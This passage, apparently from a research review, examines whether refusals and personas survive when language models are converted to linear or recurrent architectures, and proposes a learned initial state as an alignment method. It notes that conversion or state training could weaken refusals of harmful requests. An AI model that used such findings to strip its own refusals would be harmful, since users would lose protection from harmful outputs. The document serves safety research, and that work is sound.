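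Bao started with a base model that lacked the persona and added it after the conversion and repair. The result shows that a converted model can learn a persona with almost no loss on C-Eval. Bao concludes that "persona alignment survives conversion", but the experiment did not test whether a persona learned before conversion would survive. Bao also notes that the final model's refusals are unstable when it picks its words partly at random, but gives no refusal rates.

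#### Would refusals survive?

No known study reports how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after conversion. The nearest evidence comes from Llewellyn and colleagues, who compared Llama 3.2 with its converted version, Llamba, on a few attacks but not on plain harmful requests.

Refusals may survive linearization because it replaces the attention layers but starts from the original feed-forward layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of safety-trained models into their untrained counterparts and found that refusal depends mostly on the feed-forward layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) argues that attention helps recognize harm and the feed-forward layers turn that recognition into a refusal. It also found that base models already represent harm, so a student might not have to learn this from scratch.

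Bao's result is a reason for doubt. The student's feed-forward layers presumably held much of the knowledge it needed, but they received slightly different inputs from the new layers. The student also got almost no practice at answering multiple-choice questions by letter, because it trained on ordinary text. Such text also contains few harmful requests in chat format followed by refusals. A student could therefore match the original on web text and still recognize harm, but no longer refuse.

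Developers could reduce this risk by including harmful prompts and system prompts in the conversion data, so that the student learns the original's replies to them. They should also score complete replies that the student writes itself. Bao cites a conversion by Kostelec and Guo in which the student scored within 0.2 points of the original when the test compared the probabilities of given answers, but 20.8 points lower when both models had to write their own.

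A variant of Bao's test could check whether a model uses the details in its system prompt. An evaluator could set the refund limit to $50, $80, $120 and $200 in four otherwise identical system prompts and request a $100 refund under each. A model that makes the same decision every time is not using the limit.

### A learned initial state

Some alignment methods would be possible only in a model with a recurrent state. For example, a developer could leave the model's weights unchanged and use gradient descent to find a starting state that makes the model behave as if it had read a system prompt. An operator would then load this state, instead of the usual zeros, at the start of every conversation.

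Such a starting state would fade and get overwritten like anything the model reads, so it would not solve the problem of retention. Training on long conversations might find one that lies in the slowest-decaying parts of memory, and the software could also add it again at intervals.

In a hybrid, a learned state would give the attention layers no rule text to look up. It might work for a reply language or a persona, but probably not for an exact refund limit. It would also be hard to audit, since neither the operator nor an evaluator could read the rule in it.

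Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's nonzero starting states and Paulo and colleagues' French story show that parts of this idea work, although neither experiment trained the state. To test it for alignment, researchers could train a starting state on an operator's rules and compare it with the same rules written as a system prompt, both at the beginning of a conversation and after tens of thousands of tokens. They should also check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because training the state only for helpfulness could weaken refusals without changing the weights.
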